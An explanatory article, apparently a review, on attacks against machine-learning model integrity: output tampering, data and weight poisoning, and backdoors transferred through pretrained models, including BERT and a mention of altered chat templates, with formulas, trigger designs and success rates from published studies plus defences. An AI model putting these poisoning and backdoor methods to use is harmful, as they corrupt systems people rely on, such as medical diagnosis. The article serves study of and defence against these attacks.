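# Attacks on machine-learning model integrity through output manipulation and transfer learning

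## What model integrity means and where it can be lost

An attack on the integrity of a machine-learning model is deliberate interference that makes the model, or the system around it, produce outputs that serve the attacker's aim instead of the intended one. Security researchers call the result an integrity violation. The attacker may change an answer after the model has produced it, interfere with the system that runs the model, or corrupt the model before its users obtain it. Few developers can afford to train a large model from scratch, so most adapt one that somebody else has trained, and they can inherit its faults along with its abilities.

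OWASP's *Machine Learning Security Top 10* (2023), a list compiled by volunteers at a software-security foundation, describes a hypothetical hospital that uses a model to diagnose disease. An attacker gains access to the model's output and alters it, so patients receive the wrong treatment and some may die. OWASP gives few details, so suppose that the model reads chest X-rays. One patient's image contains a 6-millimetre nodule, an early lung cancer, but the doctor's screen shows "no abnormality". An attacker could have caused that answer at any of five points.

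### Tracing the wrong answer back

Integrity can also be lost between the model and the doctor's screen. The answer crosses the hospital network, is stored in a database and passes through display software, and anyone who can write to one of these can replace "nodule" with "no abnormality". This attack, called output tampering, changes a model's answer after the model produces it and before a person or program uses it. Testing the model would not reveal the tampering, because the model itself works as it should. A log kept beside the model would reveal it, because the logged answer would differ from the displayed one. OWASP recommends tamper-evident logs, digital signatures on results and encrypted connections, and it lists insiders among the likely attackers.

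Integrity can also be lost in the software and hardware that run the model. An attacker might alter the program itself or a third-party library it depends on, as Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) note in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Hardware can be attacked through rowhammer, in which an ordinary program disturbs memory cells on the machine it shares with the model. Vassilev and colleagues describe this as a way to learn secrets, but it can also flip a stored bit. If that bit belongs to the model, the running model changes while the file on disk stays the same.

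A model's integrity can also be lost through the files it comes in. Most of their content is weights, the numbers adjusted in training that determine how the model turns an image into an answer. PromptRiskDB, a catalogue of threats to AI systems, points out that loading a model often means running code saved in the model file, so the file can contain ordinary malware. A language model usually also comes with a chat template, a small program that turns a conversation into the text the model reads. Someone can add an instruction to the template without changing any weights. Some developers also share learned prompts, strings of numbers that steer a model towards a task. *BAPLe++* (2026) found that malicious behaviour hidden in such prompts could carry over from one medical model to another, though unevenly.

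The weights themselves may be corrupt, which is called model poisoning. Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, warn that an attacker can edit an open model so that it holds false medical information while its benchmark scores stay the same. A hospital can detect changes made after publication by comparing its copy with a fingerprint posted by the publisher. This check misses corruption that was already in the publisher's copy, because the fingerprints still match. Small add-on weight files called adapters carry a similar risk, which *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models* describes for medical language models.

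A model's integrity can be lost as early as its training data, which an attacker can corrupt through data poisoning. In *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) imagine a case very close to the one above. During routine contributions, an insider adds about 250 manipulated images to a training set of a million, or 0.025% of it. The resulting model misses early lung cancers, more often in some demographic groups than in others, and nobody notices for years. Abtahi and colleagues conclude from 41 security studies that 100 to 500 bad samples can be enough to poison a model, regardless of the dataset's size. Their hospital scenarios are threat modelling and aren't based on any recorded incident.

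An attacker could also alter the X-ray by adding a faint pattern that makes a sound model misread it. Vassilev and colleagues call this evasion and count it as an integrity violation, although the attacker changes only the input and does not tamper with the model or the answers it returns.

### Integrity, confidentiality and availability

The official US definitions in NIST's glossary entry for *information security* divide security into three parts. Integrity means "guarding against improper information modification or destruction", confidentiality means limiting who may see information, and availability means people can get to it reliably and on time. At a hospital, someone who swaps a diagnosis breaches integrity, a thief who copies patients' scans breaches confidentiality, and someone who floods the server until no results arrive attacks availability.

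OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview* counts unwanted manipulation of a model's behaviour as a form of modification. The meaning of "modification" is less obvious for a model's behaviour than for a patient record, since nobody wrote the behaviour down line by line.

*Security and Privacy*, a textbook chapter from Carnegie Mellon University, classifies data poisoning by the attacker's goal. Poisoning breaks availability if it makes the model too inaccurate to use, and integrity if it produces the attacker's desired answer for one chosen input without affecting the others. The targeted kind is harder to notice, because people soon switch off a model that fails on everything.

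### Why a wrong answer does not show an attack

Vassilev and colleagues leave plain inaccuracy out of their taxonomy because an integrity violation requires deliberate interference, and models make mistakes without it. People make mistakes too. Radiologists may miss up to 30% of lung nodules on chest X-rays, according to a figure cited in *Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues, 2025).

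The missed nodule could realistically have an innocent explanation. In *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography*, Muthyala, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested five large pretrained image models of a kind that developers increasingly use for chest X-ray tools. Each model condenses an image into one list of numbers, and the diagnostic tool works from that list. The researchers made tiny changes to X-rays and checked whether a simple classifier could tell from the list which images they had changed. It scored between 0.500 and 0.524 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When they used only the numbers for the affected patch of the image, the score rose to about 1.0. The models had therefore encoded the changes but lost them when condensing the whole image into one list. With real lesions, the score was up to 0.243 lower for small lesions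 than for large ones of the same type.

The same models scored between 0.642 and 0.913 on diseases that show across the whole chest. A hospital that tested the models only on those diseases would have had little reason to suspect a blind spot.

Deliberate damage can look much like unintended error. Abtahi and colleagues describe a scenario in which missed cancers raise no alarm because they resemble known disparities in health care. Goh and colleagues point out that staff can also mistake a defect planted before deployment for an attack on the running system. To confirm a suspected attack, an investigator needs evidence beyond the error itself: a displayed answer that differs from the logged one, weights that differ from the published ones, or errors that appear when a particular mark is present and stop when it is removed. Even a mismatch between the displayed and logged answers could come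 from an ordinary software bug.

### How a derived model inherits from its base

A neural network processes an image in layers, each working on the output of the layer before. Early layers tend to respond to simple patterns like edges and patches of colour, and later layers to combinations that matter for the task. Researchers call these learned responses features.

Pretraining is an expensive first round of training on a large, general dataset. Transfer learning means building a model for a new task from a model already trained on a different task. The pretrained model is the base model, and the one made from it is the derived model; older papers call them "teacher" and "student". Transfer learning is especially useful in medicine because, as Phuntsho and colleagues note, medical datasets tend to be small and labelling them takes costly experts.

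In the version of transfer learning that needs the least computation, the developer copies every layer of the base model except the last and adds a new last layer. The developer freezes the copied layers, so their weights do not change, and trains only the new layer. As the conference poster *Risks of Transferring Knowledge from Deep* (2018) explains, for a network of N layers this reduces the computation to roughly that of training a one-layer network.

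A little notation shows what the developer gives up. Write g for the copied layers and h for the new one, so that the derived model's answer to an image x is

f(x) = h(g(x)).

The new layer receives only g(x), not the image. If two images x and x′ produce the same features, so that g(x) = g(x′), then f(x) = f(x′) however the hospital trained the new layer. A nodule that does not change g(x) therefore cannot change the output of any model built on those frozen layers. An attacker can exploit this by adding a small mark that gives an image of a diseased lung the same features as an image of a healthy one. Every derived model that classifies the healthy image correctly will then classify the diseased one as healthy too.

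Developers can also unfreeze some or all of the copied layers. Fine-tuning means training a base model further on a smaller dataset, which changes some or all of its weights. *Representation Transfer of Foundation Models for Ultra-Widefield Retinal Imaging* (2026) fine-tuned only the final block of the image-reading part, at a twentieth of the learning rate used for the new layers. In full fine-tuning, which *BrainDINO* (2026) compares with freezing on brain scans, the old and new parts train together. Full fine-tuning can perform much better than freezing. For detecting kidney abnormalities on CT scans, *Multi-Granularity 3D Kidney Lesion Characterization from CT Volumes* (2026) reports a best score of 0.605 from a simple classifier on frozen features and 0.840 after full fine-tuning, both on a scale from 0.5 to 1.

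Fine-tuning weakens the influence of a model's earlier training but does not necessarily remove it. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues tested this in a classic 2014 experiment, *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*. They split 1,000 image categories into two halves, trained an eight-layer network on one half, and moved its layers into a network for the other. The first two layers transferred almost perfectly even when frozen, while later ones transferred less well. Surprisingly, when every layer was allowed to change, the networks with transferred layers still did better after 450,000 further training steps than networks trained only on the second half, by 1.6% on average. Longer training did not explain the gain, since control networks trained for as long on a single half did not improve in the same way.

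That result concerns useful features in small networks and does not prove that a malicious feature would last as long, but it fits how fine-tuning works. Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights and adjusts them to reduce errors on the new data. If the new data never triggers a hidden behaviour, training does not directly penalise it. The behaviour may still fade as a side effect of other changes, and experiments are needed to measure how often that happens.

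### Backdoors and how researchers measure them

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a particular pattern, word or condition, called the trigger, is present. The trigger could be a small white square in one corner of an X-ray, or an odd phrase in the text given to a language model. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so a test on ordinary inputs will usually miss the backdoor.

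Researchers express a backdoor's strength as its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that yield the attacker's chosen output:

attack success rate = (triggered inputs that yield the chosen output) ÷ (all triggered inputs tested)

Suppose a tester adds the white square to 200 X-rays with nodules, and the model reports "no abnormality" for 170. The attack's success rate is 85%. But a weak model might have missed 30 of those nodules anyway, so testers also need the model's error rate on the same images without the square and its accuracy on clean data.

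Definitions of a successful attack vary a little. *Birds look like cars* (2025), which attacked an image classifier designed to be easy to interpret, counts any change in prediction caused by the trigger, whether or not it is to a particular answer. On skin-lesion photographs and bone X-rays, the attack succeeded about 85% of the time and reduced accuracy by up to 5 percentage points. Someone with the original model might detect the attack from a drop of that size, but a hospital that has only ever had the altered copy has nothing to compare it with.

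### What the attacker knows and controls

Security researchers describe attackers by what they know about a system and what access they have to it. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data and design. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about it and may only be able to send queries and read the answers. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, and may know the design but not the weights, for example. Vassilev and colleagues consider black-box attacks the most practical, and say that researchers study white-box attacks mainly to test how a system performs in the worst case.

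Reach is a separate matter. An attacker may control part of the training data, the model's weights, the source code, or the inputs at the time of use, or may have nothing beyond query access. The hospital's possible culprits differ a good deal on both counts:

| Attacker | Controls | Needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Technician who contributes scans | Some training data | Roughly what kind of model the hospital trains |
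| Publisher of a base model | The base model's weights and packaged files | Little about the hospital |
| Supplier of a software library | Code that runs the model | How the program handles answers |
| Intruder on the hospital network | Answers in transit | The format of a result |

The intruder needs no knowledge of machine learning. The publisher knows the base model fully but may know nothing about the new layer that the hospital added. Knowing the base model can be enough, since most of a derived model may be a copy of it. It can also be enough for an outsider when the base model is public, because anyone can download it and study the part that the hospital reused.

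In most backdoor attacks, the attacker must be able to plant the behaviour and later put the trigger into an input. The second step is unnecessary if the trigger occurs naturally, as in the poisoned lung model, where a patient's membership in a certain group triggers the error.

### Two routes to the same screen

These possibilities fall into two broad groups, output manipulation and transfer-learning attacks. Output manipulation interferes with the answers of a system in use, or with the instructions and machinery that produce them. It usually affects one deployment, and the attacker needs access to that deployment or to a service it relies on. A transfer-learning attack reaches a model through the pretrained base model it was built from, so the attacker doesn't need access to the hospital. It also spreads further. Abtahi and colleagues estimate that one poisoned medical base model could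 affect 50 to 200 institutions at once, though this figure too comes from a scenario.

The routes call for different checks. Signed results and good logs protect an answer on its way to the doctor, but they don't stop a poisoned model from producing a wrong one. Careful vetting of a base model doesn't stop an intruder on the network from changing the answer. A doctor who looks at the X-ray again could catch either kind of wrong answer, if the nodule is visible enough and there is time to look.

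Output manipulation and transfer-learning attacks overlap most clearly in the files packaged with a model's weights. An attacker who republishes a popular open model with an altered chat template relies on other people's reuse to spread it, like someone who poisons the weights. But the weights are genuine, and the template changes the instructions the model receives each time it runs.

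## 2017 to 2019: attacks through reused image classifiers

By 2017, few developers who needed an image classifier trained one from scratch. Training Google's InceptionV3 had taken two weeks on eight graphics processors and about 1.28 million labelled images, and anyone could download the trained model and adapt it. *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2018) measured the benefit of adapting a model for face recognition. With ten training photographs of each of 65 people, a model adapted from a public face recogniser was right 93.47% of the time, while the same network trained from scratch did little better than guessing.

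Google, Microsoft and the PyTorch project all published tutorials recommending this kind of reuse. In *Model-Reuse Attacks on Deep Learning Systems*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2018) reported that 2,220 of the 16,167 machine-learning projects they found active on the code-sharing site GitHub in 2016 used at least one of five popular pretrained image models. Reuse saved developers data and computing time, but Ji and colleagues noted that its possible security risks had hardly been studied.

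People also shared the models through informal channels. The most popular source, the Caffe Model Zoo, was an editable wiki that listed 39 models. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) found that one well-used model no longer matched its published fingerprint, and that none of the 24 comments on it mentioned the mismatch. They suspected that an innocent update had caused it. Another 22 models had no published fingerprint.

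### A backdoor in a traffic-sign network

Gu and colleagues considered an attacker who trains a model for someone else, or uploads one for others to reuse. The user would notice if the network had extra parts, so the attacker has to fit the backdoor into its ordinary weights. Training picks the weights Θ that minimise the total error over a set of labelled images:

Θ* = argmin Σ L(F_Θ(x_i), z_i)

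Here F_Θ(x_i) is the network's output for image x_i, z_i is the image's label, and L measures how far apart the two are. The attacker can change the training examples without changing this formula. They copy some of the training images, paste the trigger onto each copy, assign the label they want, and add the copies to the training set. The network can then reach a low total error only by learning both to perform the normal task and to output the attacker's label when the trigger is present.

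Gu and colleagues first tried the attack on handwritten digits, with a single bright pixel in the corner as the trigger. They tested all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. In every case, the classifier labeled more than 99.9% of the triggered digits as the attacker's choice, and its error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points.

They then trained a detector to sort US traffic signs into stop signs, speed limits and warnings. The trigger was a sticker the size of a Post-it note, showing a yellow square, a bomb or a flower. Depending on the sticker, the backdoored networks misclassified 90.3% to 94.2% of marked stop signs as speed limits. Their average accuracy on clean signs was 87.1% to 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for a network trained without a backdoor. The researchers also stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the network classified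 it as a speed limit with 95% confidence.

Another version of the attack gave marked signs random wrong labels, and accuracy on marked signs fell to 1.3%. The last convolutional layer of this network contained three groups of neurons, the units whose values make up a layer's output, that were active only when the sticker was present. Convolutional layers scan an image for local patterns, and the fully connected layers after them combine those patterns into a decision.

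In the transfer experiment, an unsuspecting user in Sweden downloads the backdoored US network. The user keeps its convolutional layers unchanged and retrains the three fully connected layers from scratch on clean images of Swedish signs, which fall into five categories instead of the US network's three.

| Swedish network built from | Accuracy on clean signs | Accuracy on signs with the trigger |
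|---|---|---|
| Honest US network | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| Backdoored US network | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| Backdoored US network, trigger neurons strengthened 20 times | 68.3% | 45.1% |
| Backdoored US network, trigger neurons strengthened 100 times | 59.4% | 30.8% |

The trigger lowered the honest network's accuracy by 2.5 points, perhaps because a sticker hides part of the sign. It lowered the backdoored network's accuracy by 13.3 points, about 11 of which come from the backdoor. The 25% drop reported in the abstract of *BadNets* fits only the strengthened version, in which the attacker multiplies the weights leading into the trigger neurons by 20. Strengthening also reduced accuracy on clean signs, so a user comparing several models might have rejected the result. The plain version was slightly more accurate than the honest network on clean signs, so it would have scored better in an ordinary test.

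Gu and colleagues counted any loss of accuracy in this experiment as a successful attack. Their attacker could make errors more likely in the Swedish network but could not choose which errors it made. Choosing them would be harder because the user has discarded the layers that connected the trigger to an answer.

### Attacking through an honest base model

An attacker may not need to tamper with the base model. Wang and colleagues assumed an attacker who can download the public base model but can't see inside the model derived from it. The attack relies on frozen layers, because any two images that produce the same features at those layers get the same classification.

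Suppose the attacker wants a face recogniser to mistake one person, shown in photograph x_s, for another, shown in photograph x_t. The attacker looks for an altered photograph x′ that solves this problem:

minimise D(T_K(x′), T_K(x_t)) subject to d(x′, x_s) < P

T_K(x) is the output of the base model's layer K for image x, and D is the distance between two such outputs. The function d measures how different the altered photograph looks from the original, and P is the largest difference allowed. For d, Wang and colleagues used structural dissimilarity, a score that is 0 for identical images and matches human perception better than a pixel-by-pixel comparison. They set P low enough that they could not see the changes. The attack took about two minutes per pair of images on one graphics card.

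They tested the attack on four derived models, choosing for each task the way of adapting the base model that gave the best accuracy:

| Task | Layers frozen | Attacker's chosen answer | Any wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 15 of 16 | 92.6% | 100% |
| Irises | 15 of 16 | 95.9% | 100% |
| Traffic signs | 10 of 16 | 43.7% | 95.35% |
| Flowers | 0 of 50 | 1.1% | 37.25% |

The attack weakens as fewer layers stay frozen, but the tasks, base models and permitted distortion also differ from row to row. Results from the face model alone help explain the pattern. The attack succeeded more than 88% of the time when the attacker matched features at layer 13 or later, but only about 1% of the time at layer 10 or earlier. Early layers detect lines and edges, which an invisible change to a photograph can't alter much. A developer who freezes only the early layers therefore leaves the attacker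 only features that are hard to match.

The attacker also has to know which base model the developer used. Wang and colleagues found a way to identify it with a few queries. When only the last layer is new, the derived model computes its scores as

S(x) = W · T(x) + B

where T(x) is the list of features from the frozen layers, and W and B are the weights and constants of the new layer. For each candidate base model, the attacker makes a probe image that drives every feature to zero. If the candidate is right, only B is left, and its values turn out to be nearly equal. Wang and colleagues measured the spread with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality and which runs from 0 to 1. Across seven base models, it was at most 0.058 for the right candidate and at least 0.443 for the wrong ones.

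The researchers then followed the three companies' tutorials and attacked the models they built from them. They did not attack any real customers' models. The attack produced the chosen answer 96.5% of the time on the model from Google's tutorial and 88.0% of the time on the model from PyTorch's. Microsoft's tutorial recommended fine-tuning every layer but also offered a setting that froze all the copied layers. With that setting, the attack succeeded 99.4% of the time. Wang and colleagues told all three companies about the attack before publishing.

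In one exception to this pattern, Wang and colleagues built a PyTorch version in which training could change every layer, and the attack still worked 87.4% of the time. They attributed this to training for 25 passes through the data at a learning rate of 0.001, which changed the weights only slightly.

Retraining more layers is not always practical. With 50 photographs per person, unfreezing two more layers cut the face model's accuracy from 97.69% to 19.1%. On traffic signs and flowers, which are less like the base model's task, unfreezing layers greatly raised accuracy. Developers whose task was close to the base model's were therefore the most exposed, since they had the best reason to freeze nearly every layer.

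As a defence, Wang and colleagues proposed retraining the derived model with a penalty that pushes its features away from the base model's. On faces, this cut the attack's success rate from 92.6% to 30.87%, but it lowered the model's accuracy by about 3 points and added two hours of training. The defence was much less effective against attackers who would accept any wrong answer; they still succeeded 91.45% of the time.

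### An attack without a picture of the target

An attacker using Wang and colleagues' method needs a photograph of the person they want to impersonate. Rezaei and Liu (2019) removed this requirement in *A Target-Agnostic Attack on Deep Models*. Their attacker has the public base model but knows nothing about the people the derived model recognises.

The attack exploits the last step of most classifiers. The final layer multiplies each feature by a weight for each class and adds these up to get a score for each class. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each score, so small gaps between scores become large gaps in confidence. Suppose one feature has a weight of 0.03 for Alice and 0.02 for Bob. In a normal face photograph the largest feature value is about 24, which puts Alice ahead by only 0.24. If an attacker can push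 that feature to 1,000, Alice is ahead by 10, and the odds in her favour are about 22,000 to 1.

The attacker picks one neuron, i, in the last frozen layer and adjusts an image x to minimise

L = γ(F(x)[i] − Y[i])² + β Σ relu(F(x)[l] − Y[l])²

where F(x)[i] is the neuron's value and Y[i] is its target, 1,000. The sum runs over all the other neurons, whose target is zero. The function relu turns negative numbers into zero, so the formula penalises the other neurons only when they are active. The constants γ and β set the balance between the two parts. The attacker shows the finished image to the derived model and, if nobody's name comes up, tries another neuron.

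On a face recogniser for five people, 87.8% of the crafted images produced a match with at least 99% confidence. With 20 people, the figure was 79.2%. Random photographs of strangers produced such a match 12.6% of the time. Limiting login attempts would offer little protection, since the first attempt usually works. The attacker can't choose at the start whom to impersonate, but needed only about 48 images on average to trigger all five identities.

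The attack is easy to detect if someone looks for it. Rezaei and Liu never saw a feature value above 47.22 in a normal face image, so a value of 1,000 stands out. When they limited the crafted images to a value of 200, the success rate fell to 0.27%. They also replaced the softmax classifier with one that checks whether the features as a whole look normal. It rejected every crafted image but accepted 7.38% of strangers' faces. The attack doesn't limit how odd the image may look, so it is better suited to an unattended login than to a checkpoint with a guard.

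*Headless Horseman* (2020) described another attack through the public feature extractor that requires no knowledge of the victim's data or classes. The paper warned against using public pretrained networks for sensitive purposes without precautions.

### Editing the weights of a feature extractor

Ji and colleagues also studied malicious base models. Their attacker edits a small share of the weights in a trained model, rather than retraining it on poisoned data, so that one particular input gets the wrong answer. That input could be a photograph of the attacker's own face, which the attacker wants the system to mistake for an employee's, or an image of one patient's skin lesion. The attacker doesn't know what final layers the developer will add, what data the developer will use or whether the developer will fine-tune the whole model.

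The method needs one trigger input and one reference input from the class that the attacker wants. It begins by making noisy copies of both and finding the features that stay large and steady across the copies. Each feature's score is its mean divided by its standard deviation:

s_i = μ_i / σ_i

For every weight in a chosen layer, the attacker then calculates how far a change would move the trigger's important features towards those of the reference, and how much it would disturb the reference itself. The attacker changes only the weights that move the trigger's features a lot and disturb the reference little, and repeats the process until the trigger's features stop moving.

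At the best settings, the attack worked in 98% of trials on skin lesions, 97% on faces and 96% on spoken digits. In each trial, Ji and colleagues built a new malicious model around one chosen input, so these rates aren't directly comparable with those for a sticker that works on any image. Accuracy on other inputs fell by at most 0.6 percentage points. The attack could also target ten inputs in a single skin-cancer model, and it worked on all ten in 90% of trials.

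The attack still worked when Ji and colleagues fine-tuned the entire skin-cancer system, with no layers frozen. After 400 or more passes through the data, the success rate settled at about 96%. In the speech model, edits to the middle layers lasted best. Fine-tuning tended to undo edits close to the output, while edits close to the input had to be so large that they damaged the model.

Ji and colleagues suggest that a network with millions of weights can memorise a single input without much effect on how it handles others. When they removed half of the face model's filters, leaving it less capacity to memorise, the attack became less successful, but the model also performed worse.

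### Latent backdoors

In *Regula Sub-rosa*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2019) sought a trigger that would work on any image and produce a chosen answer, even one the base model could not yet give. In their example, a public face model does not recognise Elon Musk. An attacker plants a backdoor in it, and Tesla later adapts the model for its own staff, adding Musk as a class. The adapted model then identifies anyone wearing the trigger mark as Musk.

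They called this a latent backdoor, one that stays inactive, even when its trigger is present, until someone adapts the model. The attacker ties the trigger to the features of Musk's face instead of his name, so the backdoor does not need an output called "Musk".

1. **Add the target class.** The attacker gives the base model a temporary last layer and retrains it on pictures of the target and of other people, so that it learns features that distinguish the target.

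2. **Design the trigger.** A triggered image is

   A(x) = (1 − m) ∘ x + m ∘ Δ

   where m is 1 inside a small square and 0 elsewhere, Δ is the pattern in the square, and ∘ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The attacker searches for the Δ that makes the features of triggered images at layer K as close as possible to those of real pictures of the target. The weights don't change in this step.

3. **Plant the backdoor.** The attacker records φ, the target's typical features at layer K, and retrains the model to minimise

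   J = ℓ(y, F(x)) + λ · D(F^K(A(x)), φ)

The first term is the ordinary error on a clean image x with correct label y, and reducing it keeps the model accurate. The second is the distance between the triggered image's features at layer K and the target's features. Reducing it trains the first K layers to produce features like the target's for any triggered image, so the rest of the network processes that image much as it would the target. λ sets the balance between the two terms.

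4. **Remove the evidence.** The attacker puts the original last layer back, so the target no longer appears among the model's answers.

5. **Publish.** The attacker releases the model with the usual advice about which layers to freeze, making sure that the first K are among them.

The developer unknowingly completes the attack by freezing the recommended layers and training new ones on genuine photographs that include the target. The new layers learn to output the target's name whenever they receive the target's features, and an image of anyone that contains the trigger produces those features.

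Yao and colleagues used a square trigger covering 4% of the image and at most 50 pictures of the target. The attack success rate was 100% for faces, irises and traffic signs, and 96.6% for handwritten digits. The trigger's design mattered, as random patterns succeeded less than 20% of the time on traffic signs. Three of the four derived models were slightly more accurate than ones built from a clean base, but the face model's accuracy was 91.8% instead of 97.4%.

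The attack also worked with pictures that came from different sources than the developer's. It succeeded 100% of the time with smartphone photographs of US stop signs and 99.8% of the time with low-resolution pictures of a politician. An attacker who doesn't know which politician will become president can plant backdoors for several candidates in advance. The success rate stayed close to 100% for up to three targets and fell to 60% for nine.

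Existing defences worked poorly. One method scans a model's output classes for hidden triggers, but it can't find the backdoor in the base model, which doesn't yet include the target class, and it reconstructed the wrong trigger in the derived model. Removing little-used neurons weakened the backdoor only when it also severely reduced accuracy. Blurring the input worked better, but enough blurring to bring the attack's success rate under 20% also brought accuracy below 65%.

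### When the early layers do not stay frozen

Retraining more layers stopped the latent backdoor. Yao and colleagues planted one at layer 14 of a 16-layer face model and varied how many layers the developer froze. The attack success rate fell from 100% to 0% once the developer retrained any layer before the fourteenth. Retraining all 16 layers is safer for a developer who doesn't know where the backdoor is, but accuracy fell as the developer retrained more layers because there was too little data to train them well.

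Yao and colleagues could not plant an effective backdoor much earlier than layer 14, because the early layers of a face model produce around 25,000 numbers each and the search for suitable weights did not converge. They thought an attacker with more data and computing power might succeed.

The other attacks depended on frozen layers to very different degrees:

| Attack | Result with early layers frozen | Result with more or all layers retrained |
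|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues: backdoor from poisoned training data | Trigger cuts accuracy from 74.9% to 61.6% | No test |
| Wang and colleagues: matching a target's features | 92.6% success (faces) | 1.1% (flowers); 87.4% after gentle fine-tuning (PyTorch) |
| Rezaei and Liu: one extreme feature | 87.8% success (five faces) | Weaker but still effective |
| Ji and colleagues: edited weights for one input | 100% success (speech) | About 96% (speech) |
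| Yao and colleagues: latent backdoor | 100% success (faces) | 0% |

Ji's and Yao's results differ sharply, even though both teams attacked 16-layer face networks trained on the same collection of faces. The most likely explanation is that the two attacks have to preserve different things. Ji's has to keep one image, and slight variations of it, on the wrong side of a decision boundary, while Yao's has to turn every image with a square in the corner into a convincing copy of the target, which probably takes a more delicate arrangement of weights. But the two teams also edited different layers and trained on different data, and neither tried the other's attack under its own conditions.

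"Fine-tuned" was also too loose a term to settle the question, because it covered both the 25 gentle passes in the PyTorch tutorial, which left Wang's attack almost intact, and the hundreds of passes in Ji's experiments. How much the weights change probably matters more than whether the developer was free to change them, but none of the five studies systematically varied the amount of change across attacks.

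By the end of 2019, nobody had shown that a trigger could work on any image, produce a chosen answer and survive thorough retraining of every layer, though researchers later built attacks meant to survive full fine-tuning. Rezaei and Liu called detection an open problem in their 2019 review, *Security of Deep Learning Methodologies*. Gu and colleagues had suggested inspecting the parts of a network that never become active during testing, and they wanted model repositories to require digital signatures. Neither signatures nor fingerprints can expose a backdoor that the publisher planted.

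All these experiments used models that the researchers had built or adapted themselves, so they don't show how often anyone attacked a real system this way. OWASP included transfer-learning attacks in its 2023 list of machine-learning threats.

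## 2020 to 2022: poisoned encoders and language models built for reuse

By 2020, developers were using the same base models for a much wider range of work. They downloaded Google's BERT, a language model trained on unlabelled text, from public repositories such as Hugging Face and fine-tuned it on their own data for tasks such as filtering spam, detecting abusive posts and finding names in documents. Developers were also starting to reuse image encoders, which turn a picture into a list of features. OpenAI trained an encoder called CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and text from the internet, and other people could build many different classifiers on it.

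Anyone who poisoned such a model could reach many more systems, but the methods of 2017 to 2019 were not easy to apply to it. A model trained on unlabelled text has no output classes to attack, and its publisher can't know which classes later users will add. In *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All*, Shen, Ji and colleagues (2021) also point out that developers who adapt language models usually retrain every weight, so an attacker can't rely on any layers staying frozen.

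BERT splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up an embedding, a list of numbers, for each one. Twelve layers then combine information from across the text and produce an output representation, a list of 768 numbers, for every token. BERT also adds a special marker at the start of each text, and classifiers built on BERT commonly use only that marker's output representation.

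### Why fine-tuning erases a backdoor, and how to resist it

Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, tried to plant a backdoor in BERT that would survive the retraining of every weight. Their attacker knows what kind of task the user has in mind, but not the user's training settings. The attacker looks for poisoned weights θ_P that solve

θ_P = argmin L_P(FT(θ))

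The attacker chooses the weights θ, but the user fine-tunes them, producing the weights FT(θ). L_P measures how far the fine-tuned model is from giving the attacker's label to texts that contain the trigger. The model must also do the user's task about as well as usual, or the user may become suspicious.

A simple approach is to ignore the fine-tuning and train the base model on poisoned data, as Gu and colleagues did with traffic signs. Kurita and colleagues used a short calculation to show why this can fail. The gradient of an error, written ∇L, is the direction in which changing the weights increases that error fastest, so training takes small steps the opposite way. If L_FT is the error on the user's task and η is the learning rate, one step of fine-tuning changes the backdoor's error by roughly

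L_P(θ − η∇L_FT) − L_P(θ) ≈ −η (∇L_P · ∇L_FT)

When the two gradients point in broadly opposite directions, their product is negative and the right-hand side is positive. A step that improves the user's task then weakens the backdoor. The attacker can discourage this by adding a penalty during poisoning:

L_P(θ) + λ max(0, −∇L_P · ∇L_FT)

The penalty is zero unless the gradients conflict, and λ sets its strength. It favours weights at which the backdoor works and the user's first fine-tuning step won't harm it. The calculation covers only one small step, but a user takes many, so experiments had to show whether the protection lasts. The attacker also needs data to estimate L_FT, which can be the user's own dataset, if it is public, or data from a similar task.

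Kurita and colleagues added a second technique, embedding surgery. They chose rare strings such as "cf" and "bb" as triggers, because fine-tuning hardly changes the embedding of a word that rarely appears in the user's data. To attack a classifier of film reviews, they found ten words strongly associated with positive reviews, averaged those words' embeddings, and replaced each trigger's embedding with the average. They then trained the model with the penalty.

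The table compares plain poisoning with the combined method. The attack success rate covers only texts that did not already belong to the attacker's chosen class. The score on clean text is accuracy for sentiment. For the other tasks it is macro F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms. Unpoisoned models scored 92.9 on sentiment, 80.2 on toxicity and 99.0 on spam.

| Task | Attacker's data | Plain poisoning: success / clean score | Penalty and surgery: success / clean score |
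|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | User's dataset | 100% / 91.5 | 100% / 92.3 |
| Sentiment | IMDb film reviews | 14.5% / 83.1 | 100% / 92.2 |
| Toxicity | User's dataset | 99.2% / 78.3 | 100% / 79.3 |
| Toxicity | Twitter posts | 79.5% / 77.3 | 100% / 80.9 |
| Spam | User's dataset | 97.1% / 41.0 | 57.8% / 98.8 |
| Spam | Another email collection | 97.3% / 41.0 | 60.5% / 68.8 |

The IMDb row overstates the new method's advantage. With reviews from Yelp or Amazon, plain poisoning also succeeded 100% of the time on sentiment and lowered accuracy by only about two points. Spam was much harder to attack. Plain poisoning ruined the filter, and the combined method preserved it only when the attacker had the user's dataset. Even then, the filter let through only a little over half of the triggered spam. Kurita and colleagues suspected that spam contains so many obvious signs, such as repeated get-rich-quick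 offers, that a few odd strings can't outweigh them.

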